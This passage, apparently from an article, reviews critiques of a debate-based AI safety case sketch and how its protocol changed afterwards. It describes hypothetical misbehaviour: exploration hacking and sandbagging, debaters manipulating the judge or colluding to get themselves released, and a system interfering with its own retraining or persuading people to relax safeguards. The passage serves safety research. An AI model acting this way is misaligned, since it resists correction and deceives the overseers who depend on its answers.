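One critic in the discussion of the sketch argued that ruling out exploration hacking is nearly as hard as making an AI system trustworthy. Suppose a system has learned a password that people could verify but would never guess. A complete solution would have to make the system output the password, even though training would almost never find it by trial and error. Buhl and colleagues are more optimistic because their version of the problem has a clear objective. They need to show only that the system isn't giving up much reward, without defining or detecting bad intentions.

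That answer depends on an accurate reward, since thorough exploration also turns up the false answers that judges reward.

Another critic expected two very capable debaters to compete at manipulating the judge instead of conveying difficult truths. One of the sketch's authors was also unsure, but thought that splitting a debate into subclaims should favour honesty, because a debater can lose over a single inconsistency and can't hide it among many claims. This works only if the opponent can find the inconsistency, and an obfuscated argument prevents that.

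The same critic worried that the debaters and the simulated judge might work together to persuade people to release them. The author agreed that the low-stakes part of the case was its weakest and that the sketch should have emphasized the risk of the safeguards failing more. For example, the system might interfere with its own retraining or persuade people to relax the safeguards. To address collusion between the debaters alone, the author again relied on evidence about exploration, since a debater that keeps quiet about a flaw gives up reward.

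The critic also doubted that a debate could come close to proving answers to the questions that matter most, such as whether to release the next AI system, because these require predicting how a complicated world will react. Under a rule that withholds verdicts on delicate arguments, many of these questions might get no answer. Wei Dai also asked how well debate needed to compete with other ways of using AI. If a debate system leaves too many questions unanswered, companies may switch to a system that answers them all without the protection of this rule.

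### What has changed since the sketch

Buhl and colleagues posted the paper on 6 May 2025 and revised it two days later. The debate protocol they had in mind was still unpublished, and its main theorem has since needed the correction described above. Even after that correction, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that "the full safety case sketch has a lot more holes to fill".

According to the sketch, the protocol returns no answer when an argument is unstable, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Under the corrected rules, however, the prover always answers "true" or "false", and instability can only lower its payoff. This discourages unstable arguments during training but doesn't mark an individual answer as unreliable. A company that wants the system to withhold answers that rest on unstable arguments has to add a separate test.

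The sensitivity check in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* could serve as that test, because its guarantee holds for each question separately. If the judges answer the leaf questions correctly, the company could then calculate how many debates a paper must survive before use, instead of guessing.
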